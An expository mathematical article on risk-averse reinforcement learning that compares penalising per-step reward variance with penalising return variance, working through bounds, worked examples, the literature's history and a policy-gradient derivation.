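# Penalising per-step reward variance in place of return variance in reinforcement learning

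## Two ways to measure the variance of a policy's rewards

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number that follows each action, such as a trading program's daily profit or the negative of a robot's energy use. In the standard setting only the expected total counts, so a safe course of action and a risky one are equally good if their expected totals are the same. Risk-averse reinforcement learning favours the safer one, often by subtracting a penalty for variance. The idea comes from finance, where Markowitz proposed in 1952 to judge a portfolio by the mean and variance of what it earns. *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2025) follows the problem from his static version to decisions over many periods.

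When a policy runs for many periods, "variance" can refer to two quantities. One is how much the total reward varies across runs of the same policy. The other is how much the rewards in individual periods vary around their common mean. A designer who worries about the final result wants the first quantity kept low, but it is hard to optimise. The second is easier to optimise, and a line of work that began in 2019 penalises it instead. How much is lost by doing so depends on how the two quantities are related.

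### The decision process, the return and the occupancy measure

A Markov decision process is the usual model of an agent in an environment. It has a set of states s, a set of actions a, a reward r(s,a), a probability p(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a distribution μ of the initial state. The word "Markov" records an assumption: the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The return of one run is the discounted sum of its rewards:

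G = r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … = Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ)

The occupancy measure records how a policy divides its discounted time among the state-action pairs:

d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares sum to one, so d is a probability distribution. If the process ended after every step with probability 1 − γ, d(s,a) would be the probability that (s,a) is the last pair the agent visits. The per-step reward R is the reward at a pair drawn at random from d. As Zhang, Liu and Whiteson (2021) note in *Mean-Variance Policy Iteration for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, its mean is the mean return multiplied by 1 − γ, or E[R] = (1 − γ) E[G]. A policy that maximises one mean therefore maximises the other, but the variances have no such simple relation.

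### Return variance and per-step reward variance

The return variance is the variance of G across runs of the same policy:

Var(G) = E[(G − E[G])²]

The per-step reward variance is the variance of R under the occupancy measure:

Var(R) = Σ d(s,a) (r(s,a) − E[R])², summed over all pairs (s,a)

Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, call this second quantity "reward volatility". (In finance, volatility is often a standard deviation; theirs is a variance.) Each quantity gives an objective to maximise:

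- Mean-variance objective: E[G] − β Var(G)
- Mean-volatility objective: E[R] − λ Var(R)

The coefficients β and λ set the degree of risk aversion. They are on different scales because β multiplies the variance of a whole discounted sum of rewards, while λ multiplies the variance of a single reward. Equal values of β and λ therefore do not represent the same degree of risk aversion.

What separates the two variances is easiest to see after expanding the first. Write rₜ for the reward at time t. Then

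Var(G) = Σₜ Σᵤ γᵗ⁺ᵘ Cov(rₜ, rᵤ)

where the sums run over all pairs of times. Rewards that rise and fall together across runs push the return variance up, and rewards that offset each other pull it down. Var(R) has no cross terms of this kind. It pools all the rewards, whenever they occur, and forgets which of them belonged to the same run.

A process with two states, High and Low, illustrates this. The reward is 2 in High and 0 in Low, and a fair coin picks the initial state. Three actions are available in both states: "stay" keeps the agent where it is, "toss" sends it to High or Low with equal probability, and "switch" moves it to the other state. The discount factor γ is 0.5, and the three policies to compare are "always stay", "always toss" and "always switch".

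Under all three policies, the agent is in High with probability one half at every time step. R is therefore 2 or 0 with equal probability, which gives E[R] = 1, Var(R) = 1 and E[G] = 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. But Var(G) differs between the policies. Under "stay", the rewards in a run are either all 2 or all 0, so G is 4 or 0 and its variance is 4. Under "toss", the rewards are independent, each with variance 1, so Var(G) = 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.25) = 4/3. Under "switch", the rewards are either 2, 0, 2, 0, … or 0, 2, 0, 2, …, so G is 8/3 or 4/3 and its variance is (2/3)² = 4/9.

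| Policy | E[G] | Var(G) | E[R] | Var(R) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | 2 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| always toss | 2 | 4/3 | 1 | 1 |
| always switch | 2 | 4/9 | 1 | 1 |

The mean-volatility objective equals 1 − λ for all three policies, so it ranks them equally for every λ. The mean-variance objective ranks "switch" first for every positive β. The return variance of "switch" is one ninth that of "stay".

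So Var(R) combines differences between runs, the only source of variance under "stay", with variation within a run, the main source under "switch". In *Trading Performance for Stability in Markov Decision Processes*, Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2013) separate the two for undiscounted, infinite processes, where a run is measured by its average reward per step. Their "global variance" is the variance of that average across runs. Their "local variance" is the mean squared deviation of a run's rewards from that run's own average, and their "hybrid variance" instead uses deviations from the average over all runs, as Var(R) does. For a prominent class of strategies, the expected hybrid variance is the sum of the other two. Their example is a video stream that stutters because it delivers 6 megabits every third second and nothing in between. Every user gets an average of 2 megabits per second,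 so the global variance is zero, but the local variance is (4² + 2² + 2²)/3 = 8.

Whether variation between steps matters depends on the application, so Bisi and colleagues present per-step reward variance as more than a stand-in for return variance. They argue that return variance suits a long-term investor, whose result counts at the end of the year, while per-step variance suits a trading desk, which has to answer for its profit and loss every day. A stock price that swings all day and closes where it opened has no effect on return variance but a large effect on per-step variance. Bisi and colleagues also prove that Var(G) is at most Var(R)/(1 − γ)². This bound lets others use the per-step objective as a surrogate, optimising it when they want to reduce return variance.

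### Why return variance is hard to optimise

Computing the return variance of a given policy is not the difficulty. Sobel (1982), in *The Variance of Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gave an exact recursion for it. Let v(s) be the mean return from state s under a fixed policy, V(s) the return variance from s, and P the matrix of transition probabilities. Then

V = θ + γ² P V

where θ(s) is the variance, over the random next state s′, of the reward plus γ v(s′). In words, the variance from here on is the uncertainty about which state comes next, valued by its mean return, plus the discounted variance that remains after arriving there. Solving one linear system for v and a second for V settles the matter. For the policy "toss" above, v is 3 in High and 1 in Low, θ is 0.25 × 1 in both, and V = 0.25 + 0.25 V gives V = 1/3. Adding the variance of v over the random initial state, which is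 1, recovers the 4/3 of the table.

Choosing a policy this way is a problem for dynamic programming, the standard family of exact methods. These methods build a good policy backwards from good continuations. This relies on monotonicity, which means that if one continuation is at least as good as another from every state, it remains at least as good when the same first step precedes both. Mean returns have this property, but Sobel showed with a two-state example that variances do not.

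In Sobel's example, γ = 0.5, state 1 gives a reward of 0, and state 2 gives a reward of 1 and is never left. From state 1, the policy "go" always moves to state 2, and the policy "remain" always stays. Both are deterministic, so both have zero variance from each state. Suppose each policy is preceded by a one-step gamble that moves the agent from state 1 to state 2 with probability q and otherwise leaves it in state 1. The variance is then q(1 − q)/4 if "go" follows the gamble and q(1 − q), four times as much, if "remain" does. The variances differ because the gamble's contribution θ depends on how far apart the *means* of the continuations are. The means from states 1 and 2 are 1 and 2 under "go", and 0 and 2 under "remain". A method that compares continuations by their variances alone ignores this difference. Sobel concluded that a policy-improvement algorithm could still be run on a criterion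 such as the mean minus a multiple of the standard deviation, but that there was reason to doubt both that it would stop and that the policy it stopped at would be optimal.

If every policy under comparison had the same mean from each state, θ would depend only on the action, and Sobel's recursion would become an ordinary decision problem with discount factor γ². Xia (2017), in *Mean-Variance Optimization of Discrete Time Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, takes a similar approach and minimises variance with the mean held at a chosen constant. Fixing the mean leaves out the trade-off between mean and variance that a risk-averse agent has to make.

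The best policy may also need to remember what it has already earned. *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) gives a two-step example. The agent first chooses between stopping with nothing and receiving a random reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability. If it takes the random reward, it can then choose a further reward of 0 or 1. An agent that remembers the first reward can choose the opposite, so that its total is always 1 and the variance is zero. An agent that sees only the current state and the time cannot do this, so under a zero-variance constraint it must stop at once with nothing. For the same reason, an agent penalised for return variance may seek out losses after unexpectedly large early gains, to bring its return back to the mean.

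Later work often cites the hardness results in the same paper, which are narrower than the general claim that mean-variance optimisation is NP-hard. They concern the undiscounted total reward in a process with a finite horizon, finitely many states and actions, and rational rewards and probabilities. The problem is to decide, given two numbers m and v, whether there is a policy whose total reward has mean at least m and variance at most v. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove this NP-hard (no polynomial-time algorithm exists unless P = NP) both for policies that see the state, the time and the reward so far, and for policies that see the whole history. For policies that see only the state and the time, they prove it strongly NP-hard, meaning it stays hard even if all the numbers in the problem are small. Each result holds with and without randomised actions.

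The first proof uses the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a list of positive integers can be split into two groups with equal sums. For any such list, one can build a process that stops immediately with a total reward of 0 half of the time. Otherwise, it passes through one state per integer, where the agent chooses whether to add that integer to the total or subtract it. The total has zero variance exactly when the signed integers sum to zero, so a policy with zero variance exists exactly when the list can be split equally. Even deciding whether zero variance is attainable is therefore NP-hard.

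The hardness comes partly from large numbers. For policies that see the accumulated reward, the paper also gives pseudopolynomial algorithms, whose running time grows with the size of the numbers rather than with their count of digits. The later journal version by Mannor and Tsitsiklis (2013), *Algorithmic aspects of mean–variance optimization in Markov decision processes*, calls extending the negative results to infinite horizons straightforward but does not carry it out. Neither version treats the penalised objective E[G] − β Var(G) as such. For that objective, *The variance-penalized stochastic shortest path problem* proves that deciding whether the best value exceeds a given threshold is EXPTIME-hard when the total accumulates until the process reaches a goal state. These hardness results concern exact answers in the worst case, so a learning method may still find a decent policy on a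 particular task. Zhang and colleagues write that in practice one can only hope to bring the return variance down to a certain level.

Learning methods usually try to do this by gradient ascent, and there return variance causes trouble of a statistical kind. Let S be the sum over a run of ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ), the gradient of the log-probability of each action with respect to the policy's parameters. A standard identity gives ∇E[G] = E[G S], and in the same way ∇E[G²] = E[G² S]. Since Var(G) = E[G²] − (E[G])²,

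∇Var(G) = E[G² S] − 2 E[G] E[G S]

The first term contains the squared return. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, G can reach 100 and G² can reach 10,000, so single runs give very noisy estimates. Zhang and colleagues add that expanding G² to apply the usual noise-reduction techniques takes too much computation to be practical. Var(R) only requires squaring individual rewards, and those squares stay between 0 and 1.

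The second term is a product of two expectations, so estimating it from a single run introduces bias as well as noise. If the same run supplies both factors, the estimate of the whole gradient becomes G² S − 2 G² S = −G² S. Its average is −∇E[G²], so a learner that steps against this estimate increases the second moment of the return. An unbiased estimate takes E[G] from one run and G S from a second, independent run of the same policy, which is called double sampling. In a simulator, this requires extra runs. On a real system with a random initial state, independent repetitions can be hard to obtain. Zhang and colleagues review earlier methods that work around this problem. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor kept a running estimate of E[G] that adapts faster than the policy does, and Prashanth and Ghavamzadeh estimated gradients by perturbing the parameters at random.

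Per-step reward variance still partly has this second problem, because (E[R])² is also the square of an expectation. Bisi and colleagues need three independent sets of runs for a strictly unbiased estimate of their volatility function. They use only one set, which introduces a bias equal to the variance of the estimated mean. This bias vanishes as the number of runs grows.

The main advantage of Var(R) is that it depends on the policy only through the occupancy measure d. Once the mean E[R] is fixed, minimising Var(R) is the same as minimising E[R²], which is linear in d, so a linear program can do it. *Mean-Variance Tradeoffs in an Undiscounted MDP* uses such a program for the stationary distribution of the reward. When every policy leads to a single recurrent class of states, the program needs only one more constraint than the program for the average reward alone. For long-run averages,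 Brázdil and colleagues approximate the trade-off between mean and hybrid variance in polynomial time, but their approximation for global variance, the counterpart of return variance, takes pseudopolynomial time. These are upper bounds, so they show that the per-step version is tractable but not that the global version is intractable.

### The history of the per-step penalty

Bisi and colleagues write that their paper analyses "for the first time" the variance of the reward at each step with respect to state visitation probabilities. Operations researchers had been there thirty years earlier. Filar, Kallenberg and Lee (1989), in *Variance-Penalized Markov Decision Processes*, subtracted a penalty for variability in the stream of rewards and turned the problem into a nonlinear program over state-action frequencies. For the long-run average reward, Zhang and colleagues give the measure as

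Λ(π) = Σ d̄(s,a) (r(s,a) − J̄)²

where d̄(s,a) is the long-run share of time the policy spends in each pair and J̄ is the average reward. Replace d̄ by the discounted occupancy measure d, and J̄ by E[R], and this is Var(R) exactly.

*Variability Sensitive Markov Decision Processes* distinguished two ways of defining variability for time-average problems and showed that they differ in general. Sato and Kobayashi (2001), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Variance Penalized Markov Decision Problems*, brought the penalty into reinforcement learning. Gosavi, Das and Murray, in *Beyond Exponential Utility Functions*, learn from a Bellman equation (the basic recursion of dynamic programming) in which r minus a multiple of (r − mean reward)² replaces the reward r. Bisi and colleagues use the same squared deviation in their discounted recursion.

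The claim is doubtful even if it is restricted to discounted problems. Filar and colleagues treated a discounted criterion as well as the average one, using a program over discounted state-action frequencies. A penalty on the stream of rewards, written in terms of those frequencies, is at least closely related to Var(R). *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning via Policy Gradient Search* (2018) mentions "per-period variance" as an alternative to the overall variance of a discounted sum and notes that the components of its algorithms would also work for it, but develops the idea only for average cost.

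The discounted measure can also be seen mathematically as a special case of the older one. Any discounted process can be turned into a restarting process, which after each step continues as before with probability γ and otherwise restarts from the initial distribution μ. Zhang and colleagues point out that the average reward of the restarting process equals the discounted return of the original, up to a constant factor. The long-run distribution of the restarting process is the occupancy measure d, so its long-run reward variance, as Filar and colleagues define it, is the discounted Var(R).

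Researchers in the two literatures seem to have been unaware of each other's work, in this case and others. Brázdil and colleagues wrote in 2013 that no work had considered the hybrid variance problem, although the hybrid variance equals Λ(π) for a stationary policy whose states form a single recurrent class. Mannor and Tsitsiklis did know of the 1989 paper, but set it aside, treating its problem as qualitatively different because it concerns the variation of the reward from its average.

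In 2019, Bisi and colleagues added a bound relating the per-step penalty to the spread of discounted returns, and methods for learning with the penalty. They derive a policy gradient theorem for the mean-volatility objective that applies to parametrised policies and continuous states and actions, where there are too many state-action pairs to write out a program over their frequencies. They use the theorem to build two learning algorithms. One of them, Trust Region Volatility Optimization (TRVO), limits how much the policy can change at each update.

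## How per-step reward variance bounds return variance

The case for penalising Var(R) in order to reduce Var(G) rests on one inequality, Lemma 1 in the 2019 paper by Bisi and colleagues. For every policy,

Var(G) ≤ Var(R)/(1 − γ)²

The factor 1/(1 − γ)² reflects the difference in scale between returns and single rewards. Multiplying G by 1 − γ gives the run's weighted average reward, A = (1 − γ)G, in which the reward at time t has weight (1 − γ)γᵗ. The lemma then becomes Var(A) ≤ Var(R), so the average reward of a run varies no more than single rewards do. If Var(R) falls to zero, Var(G) must too. Otherwise, reducing Var(R) lowers the upper bound on Var(G), but Var(G) itself can rise or fall within that bound. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the policy with the smallest Var(R) need not have the smallest Var(G).

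### Proof by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

Let xₜ = rₜ − E[R] be the amount by which the reward at time t departs from the common mean. The discount weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1 − γ), and E[G] = E[R]/(1 − γ), so

G − E[G] = Σₜ γᵗ rₜ − E[R] Σₜ γᵗ = Σₜ γᵗ xₜ

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is (Σ aₜbₜ)² ≤ (Σ aₜ²)(Σ bₜ²) for any two sequences of numbers. With aₜ = √(γᵗ) and bₜ = √(γᵗ) xₜ it gives, for each single run,

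(G − E[G])² ≤ (Σₜ γᵗ)(Σₜ γᵗ xₜ²) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σₜ γᵗ xₜ²

The next step is to average both sides over runs. The left side becomes Var(G). For the right side one needs an identity that turns discounted sums along a run into averages over the occupancy measure. For any bounded function f of states and actions,

(1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ,aₜ)] = Σ d(s,a) f(s,a)

This follows from the definition of d by exchanging the order of the sums. *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bonetti, 2022) uses it to relate several risk measures to one another. Taking f(s,a) = (r(s,a) − E[R])² gives E[Σₜ γᵗ xₜ²] = Var(R)/(1 − γ). Multiplying this by the factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the Cauchy–Schwarz step gives the bound in the lemma.

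The proof holds only if rₜ is the reward the agent actually receives. So far the reward has been a fixed function of state and action, which Zhang and colleagues assume for ease of presentation. If the reward is still random once the state and action are known, computing Var(R) from mean rewards can make the bound fail. For example, suppose a process has one state and one action, and the reward at each step is 0 or 2, depending on a fair coin flip. The mean reward is always 1, so Var(R) computed from mean rewards is 0, but Var(G) is 1/(1 − γ²).

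### The exact gap

Bisi and colleagues prove the inequality but don't calculate the gap between its two sides. The law of total variance gives this gap. It states that the variance of a grouped quantity equals the variance of the group means plus the average variance within the groups.

Let the groups be runs. Drawing R from the occupancy measure amounts to a draw in two stages: pick a run, then pick a time t in that run with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ and take the reward found there. Within a given run, the mean of R is A = (1 − γ)G, and its variance is

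W = Σₜ (1 − γ)γᵗ (rₜ − A)²

which measures how much the run's rewards vary over time. Hence

Var(R) = (1 − γ)² Var(G) + E[W]

Lemma 1 follows from this identity because W is never negative. The identity is the discounted counterpart of the decomposition that Brázdil and colleagues proved for long-run averages. Var(G) corresponds to their global variance and E[W] to their local variance.

The bound holds with equality only if E[W] = 0. For γ above 0, that requires the reward to stay constant within each run, leaving aside runs of probability zero. Different runs may have different constants. The policy "always stay" in the High and Low process is exactly this case, and the other two policies show how the same Var(R) can divide differently (γ = 0.5 again):

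| Policy | Var(R) | (1 − γ)² Var(G) | E[W] |
|---|---|---|---|
| always stay | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| always toss | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| always switch | 1 | 1/9 | 8/9 |

However, no multiple of Var(G) bounds Var(R) from above. If the process always starts in High and the policy is "always switch", every run brings the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, …, so Var(G) = 0 while Var(R) = 8/9. Misrankings arise when a change of policy lowers Var(R) but raises Var(G), which happens when it lowers E[W] by more than it raises (1 − γ)² Var(G).

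The two-stage draw also explains why similar bounds hold for other risk measures. A is the average of R within a run, and averaging pulls values towards the middle. Bonetti proves that the mean absolute deviation, the average distance from the mean, satisfies MAD(G) ≤ MAD(R)/(1 − γ). The conditional value at risk, roughly the mean of the worst α share of outcomes, is better when higher and satisfies CVaR(G) ≥ CVaR(R)/(1 − γ). Both bounds divide by 1 − γ rather than its square because these measures are in units of reward, whereas variance is in squared units.

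### How loose the bound is

Suppose that the rewards in a run are independent and identically distributed with variance σ², as they are under "always toss". Then Var(R) = σ² and Var(G) = σ²/(1 − γ²), while the bound is σ²/(1 − γ)². Dividing the bound by the true value gives

(1 − γ²)/(1 − γ)² = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)

The bound is therefore 19 times too large at γ = 0.9 and 199 times too large at γ = 0.99. For standard deviations, the factor at γ = 0.99 is about 14. If single rewards have a standard deviation of 0.1, the lemma bounds the return's standard deviation at 10, but the actual value is 0.71.

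A discounted return averages over roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, and independent fluctuations largely cancel in such an average. Var(R) does not reflect this cancellation. For independent rewards at γ = 0.99, return variance accounts for one part in 199 of Var(R), about half a percent, and the rest is variation within runs. A learner penalised for Var(R) in such a task is therefore penalised almost entirely for variation that does not affect its final result.

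Independence is a convenient benchmark, but rewards in most tasks are correlated over time. The High and Low process covers the range between the extremes if the agent switches state with probability p at each step. "Always stay" is p = 0, "always toss" is p = 0.5 and "always switch" is p = 1. The correlation between rewards k steps apart is ρᵏ with ρ = 1 − 2p. Summing the covariances gives the ratio of the bound to the true return variance:

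(1 + γ)/(1 − γ) × (1 − γρ)/(1 + γρ)

| Probability of switching | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 7.2 | 67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 19 | 199 |
| 1 | 9 | 361 | 39,601 |

The tightness of the bound depends on how long good or bad spells last relative to the discount horizon. The bound is off by a factor of 2 when spells last about 20 steps on average at γ = 0.9, or about 200 steps at γ = 0.99. It is therefore most informative when luck persists, for instance when the initial state determines how well the whole run goes. It is very loose when gains and losses alternate, especially when γ is close to 1.

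### Converting between λ and β

The lemma turns into a statement about objectives once the means are included. Substituting E[G] = E[R]/(1 − γ) and the bound on Var(G) into the mean-variance objective gives

E[G] − β Var(G) ≥ E[R]/(1 − γ) − β Var(R)/(1 − γ)² = (1/(1 − γ)) (E[R] − λ Var(R)), with λ = β/(1 − γ)

When λ = β/(1 − γ), the mean-volatility objective divided by 1 − γ is a lower bound on the mean-variance objective for every policy. A larger λ also gives a lower bound, but a smaller one may not. For the "always stay" policy, the two quantities are equal at this λ, so any smaller value makes the scaled mean-volatility objective exceed the mean-variance objective.

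By the exact gap, the two sides differ by β E[W]/(1 − γ)². The rescaled surrogate is therefore the mean-variance objective with an additional penalty on variation within runs. This limits how much an agent can lose by optimising the surrogate. Write M for the mean-variance objective and L for the rescaled surrogate, let π\* be the policy that maximises M, and let π′ be one that maximises L. Then

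M(π′) ≥ L(π′) ≥ L(π\*) = M(π\*) − β E[W\*]/(1 − γ)²

where W\* is the within-run variance under π\*. The loss is small if the policy one would have wanted has steady rewards anyway, and it can be large if that policy owes its stable total to rewards that offset each other. The High and Low process with γ = 0.5 attains the limit. "Always switch" maximises M among the three policies and has E[W] = 8/9, so the loss can be at most 32β/9. The surrogate is indifferent between the three, so it may return "always stay", for which M is 2 − 4β instead of 2 − 4β/9. The difference is exactly 32β/9.

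The conversion also shows that the two coefficients are on different scales. Setting λ = β gives a guarantee only for a return-variance coefficient of (1 − γ)β, which at γ = 0.99 is one hundredth of the intended β. This mistake is easy to make because Bonetti uses the letter β in both objectives.

Setting λ = β/(1 − γ) also does not reproduce the behaviour of a mean-variance agent. It guarantees that the surrogate is a lower bound, which usually makes the agent too cautious. The λ at which the two penalties are equal depends on how rewards are correlated over time. At γ = 0.99, it is β/(1 − γ) = 100β if rewards are constant within each run, β/(1 + γ) ≈ 0.5β if they are independent, and (1 − γ)β/(1 + γ)² ≈ 0.0025β for the alternating rewards of "always switch". These values span more than four orders of magnitude, and which one applies depends partly on the policy. A designer with a particular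 β in mind is probably better off training with several values of λ and measuring the return variance of the resulting policies than relying on any formula.

### A separate mean for each time step

Some of the variation within a run is perfectly predictable. A trader who sells a large holding over several days expects the biggest losses at the start, when most of the holding still suffers from the fall in price that the sales cause. Var(R) penalises such a pattern even if it is the same in every run. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, argue that a sequence of rewards known in advance carries no financial risk, whatever its shape. They replace the common mean E[R] by a separate mean mₜ for each time step, taken over the runs that are still going at time t. Their inhomogeneous reward volatility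 is

ς² = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − mₜ)²]

Because ς² is a sum over the run, it has to be divided by the total discount weight Γ = Σₜ γᵗ to be comparable with Var(R). If the horizon is fixed, Γ is the same in every run. It equals 1/(1 − γ) for an endless discounted process and T for an undiscounted process of T steps. Let I = ς²/Γ, and let Var(R) now refer to a reward picked at time t with probability γᵗ/Γ, which agrees with the earlier definition when the process is endless. Then I lies between the two variances:

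Var(G)/Γ² ≤ I ≤ Var(R)

The right-hand inequality holds because the expected squared distance between a random variable and a constant is smallest when the constant is the variable's mean. At each time t, E[(rₜ − mₜ)²] is therefore at most E[(rₜ − E[R])²], and averaging both sides over t with weights γᵗ/Γ gives I ≤ Var(R). For the left-hand inequality, E[G] = Σₜ γᵗ mₜ, so G − E[G] = Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − mₜ). The earlier Cauchy–Schwarz argument, with mₜ in place of E[R], then gives Var(G) ≤ Γς² = Γ²I.

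The law of total variance again gives the exact difference, this time with the rewards grouped by time step instead of by run:

Var(R) = I + Σₜ (γᵗ/Γ)(mₜ − E[R])²

The last term is the variation of the planned schedule, and it is all that the new measure removes.

Cacciamani and colleagues illustrate the difference with an undiscounted two-step problem. The agent picks a number a, and the first reward is normally distributed with mean a and standard deviation |a|. The second reward is 1 minus the first, so the total is always 1 and the return variance is 0 for every a. Here I = a² and Var(R) = a² + (a − ½)². I is smallest at a = 0, where the rewards are 0 and 1 with certainty. Var(R) is smallest at a = ¼, where the rewards are somewhat random but their means are closer together.

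The refinement does not distinguish the three policies of the High and Low process when a coin picks the initial state. The mean reward is then 1 at every time step, so I = Var(R) = 1 under "stay", "toss" and "switch" alike. Like Var(R), the new measure adds up the risks of single steps and ignores whether a deviation at one step is offset later in the run. It is also harder to work with, because fixing the expected return no longer reduces the problem to minimising the mean squared reward. The measure also depends on a weighted sum of the squares of the separate means mₜ, which can differ between two policies with the same expected return.

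### Episodes that end at random

All the bounds so far rely on Γ being the same in every run. Many tasks violate this, because the episode ends when a robot falls over or a game is won. Daluiso, Pinciroli and colleagues (2023), in *CVA Hedging by Risk-Averse Stochastic-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to hedge a bank's potential losses from the default of a trading partner, and their episodes end at the default if it comes before a set maximum horizon. They count only the steps before the end, and define

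J = E[G/Γ] and ν² = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − J)²]

where Γ is now the total discount weight of the particular run and J is the mean over runs of each run's average reward. The squared deviations are summed instead of averaged, so that long episodes carry more weight than short ones. Their Lemma 3.1 asserts that Var(G) is at most Γₘₐₓν², where Γₘₐₓ is the largest value Γ can take.

A simple example contradicts the asserted bound. Suppose the reward is −1 at every step and the episode lasts 10 or 30 steps with equal probability, with no discounting. Every reward equals the mean J = −1, so ν² = 0 and the bound on the return variance is 30 × 0 = 0. But the return is −10 or −30, with mean −20 and variance 100. Discounting does not remove the contradiction, because the rewards are still constant and the returns still differ.

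The error is in the first line of the proof, which replaces G − E[G] with Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − J). That sum equals G − ΓJ, and ΓJ equals E[G] in every run only if Γ is constant. In the example, ΓJ is −10 in short episodes and −30 in long ones. These values equal the returns, so the sum is always zero and the calculation misses all of the variance. The 2026 paper that four of the same authors wrote with Cacciamani acknowledges the problem for the inhomogeneous measure. It notes that fixed rewards cut off at a random time have zero inhomogeneous volatility but positive return variance, and restricts the bound to fixed horizons.

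A valid bound has to include the variation in length. Writing

G − E[G] = (S − E[S]) + J(Γ − E[Γ]), with S = Σₜ γᵗ(rₜ − J)

and using the fact that the standard deviation of a sum is at most the sum of the standard deviations, one obtains

sd(G) ≤ √(Γₘₐₓ ν²) + |J| sd(Γ)

In the example, the first term is 0 and the second is 1 × 10, which equals the standard deviation of the return. The correction is proportional to the mean reward, so it should matter little for a hedger whose daily profits and losses nearly cancel on average, and a lot for an agent that receives the same negative reward at every step until it reaches a goal.

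The other remedy is to let the process continue after the episode ends, in a final state that the agent never leaves and where every reward is 0. The return stays the same. With γ below 1, every run now has infinitely many steps and a total weight of 1/(1 − γ), so Lemma 1 applies again. The occupancy measure includes the zeros, so Var(R) now reflects differences in episode length. At γ = 0.9, the example has returns of about −6.5 and −9.6, with a variance of 2.35. The agent spends 80 percent of its discounted time at a reward of −1 and the rest at 0, which gives Var(R) = 0.157 and a bound of 15.7. If a program averages only over the steps before the episode ends, the bound is not guaranteed to hold for the Var(R) it computes.

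Without discounting, an endless tail of zeros would have infinite weight and completely outweigh the episode. Discount factors close to 1 partly cause the same problem. At γ = 0.99, the bound in the example is 1,463, while the true variance is 68. If episodes have a maximum length, one can add zeros only up to that length. With every run extended to 30 steps, the undiscounted example has Var(R) = 2/9 and I = 1/6. Multiplied by 30², these become 200 and 150, both above the return variance of 100.

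But the added zeros count as variation even when the episode length is fixed. A policy that always finishes after 10 of the 30 steps also has Var(R) = 2/9, although its return never varies. The inhomogeneous measure avoids this penalty because it compares each reward with the mean for its time step, and here the reward drops from −1 to 0 at the same time in every run.

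## Optimising the penalty directly by policy gradient

Standard reinforcement learning algorithms maximise expected discounted sums of rewards, so they can handle a variance penalty if it takes the form of such a sum. Per-step reward variance very nearly does. Write J for the mean per-step reward E[R], or J(π) where the policy matters. The occupancy identity from the proof of Lemma 1 then gives

Var(R) = (1 − γ) E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − J)²]

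The one unusual ingredient is J, which is a property of the whole policy.

### A Bellman equation for volatility

Bisi (2022), in *Algorithms for Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, defines an action-volatility function X(s,a). It is the expected discounted sum of squared deviations when the agent starts with action a in state s and follows the policy π from then on:

X(s,a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ (rₜ − J)² | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

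Splitting off the first term gives a Bellman equation:

X(s,a) = (r(s,a) − J)² + γ E[X(s′,a′)]

where s′ is the next state and a′ the action that π takes there. The ordinary action value Q(s,a), the expected return from a pair, satisfies the same equation with r(s,a) in place of the squared deviation. For a given policy J is just a number, so the equation is linear in X, and any method that estimates Q can also estimate X.

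Sobel's recursion for return variance is also linear, but its immediate term θ(s) depends on the mean returns of the next states. In the volatility equation, the policy's choices in other states affect the immediate term only through J.

Bisi writes that his results are hard to extend to other risk measures because those measures lack a linear Bellman equation. Policy gradient methods can still optimise return variance. *Variance Adjusted Actor Critic Algorithms* (2013) extends the policy gradient theorem to an expected return with a variance penalty. Another chapter of Bisi's thesis optimises return variance with Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. Unlike the per-step penalty, this approach requires adding the reward accumulated so far to the state and giving the agent its reward only at the end of the episode.

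### Why the derivative of the mean drops out

For a fixed reward function, the policy gradient theorem states that

∇J = E[∇ log π(a|s) Q(s,a)]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters and the expectation is over pairs (s,a) drawn from the occupancy measure. Following this gradient makes actions with high Q more likely. The theorem does not allow for rewards that change with the policy, and (r − J)² does change: a new policy usually has a new J, which alters the penalty in every state.

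To see why the theorem still works here, replace J by a constant c and consider E[(R − c)²]. The parameters affect Var(R) in two ways: they change how often each reward occurs, and they shift c, which has to equal J. The shift contributes

−2 (E[R] − c) ∇J

and this is zero at c = J. The mean is the constant with the smallest expected squared deviation, so a slight shift away from it has no first-order effect. What remains is the change in how often each reward occurs, and the ordinary theorem covers that:

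∇Var(R) = E[∇ log π(a|s) X(s,a)]

For the mean-volatility objective η = J − λ Var(R), let Z(s,a) = Q(s,a) − λX(s,a). Then ∇η = E[∇ log π(a|s) Z(s,a)].

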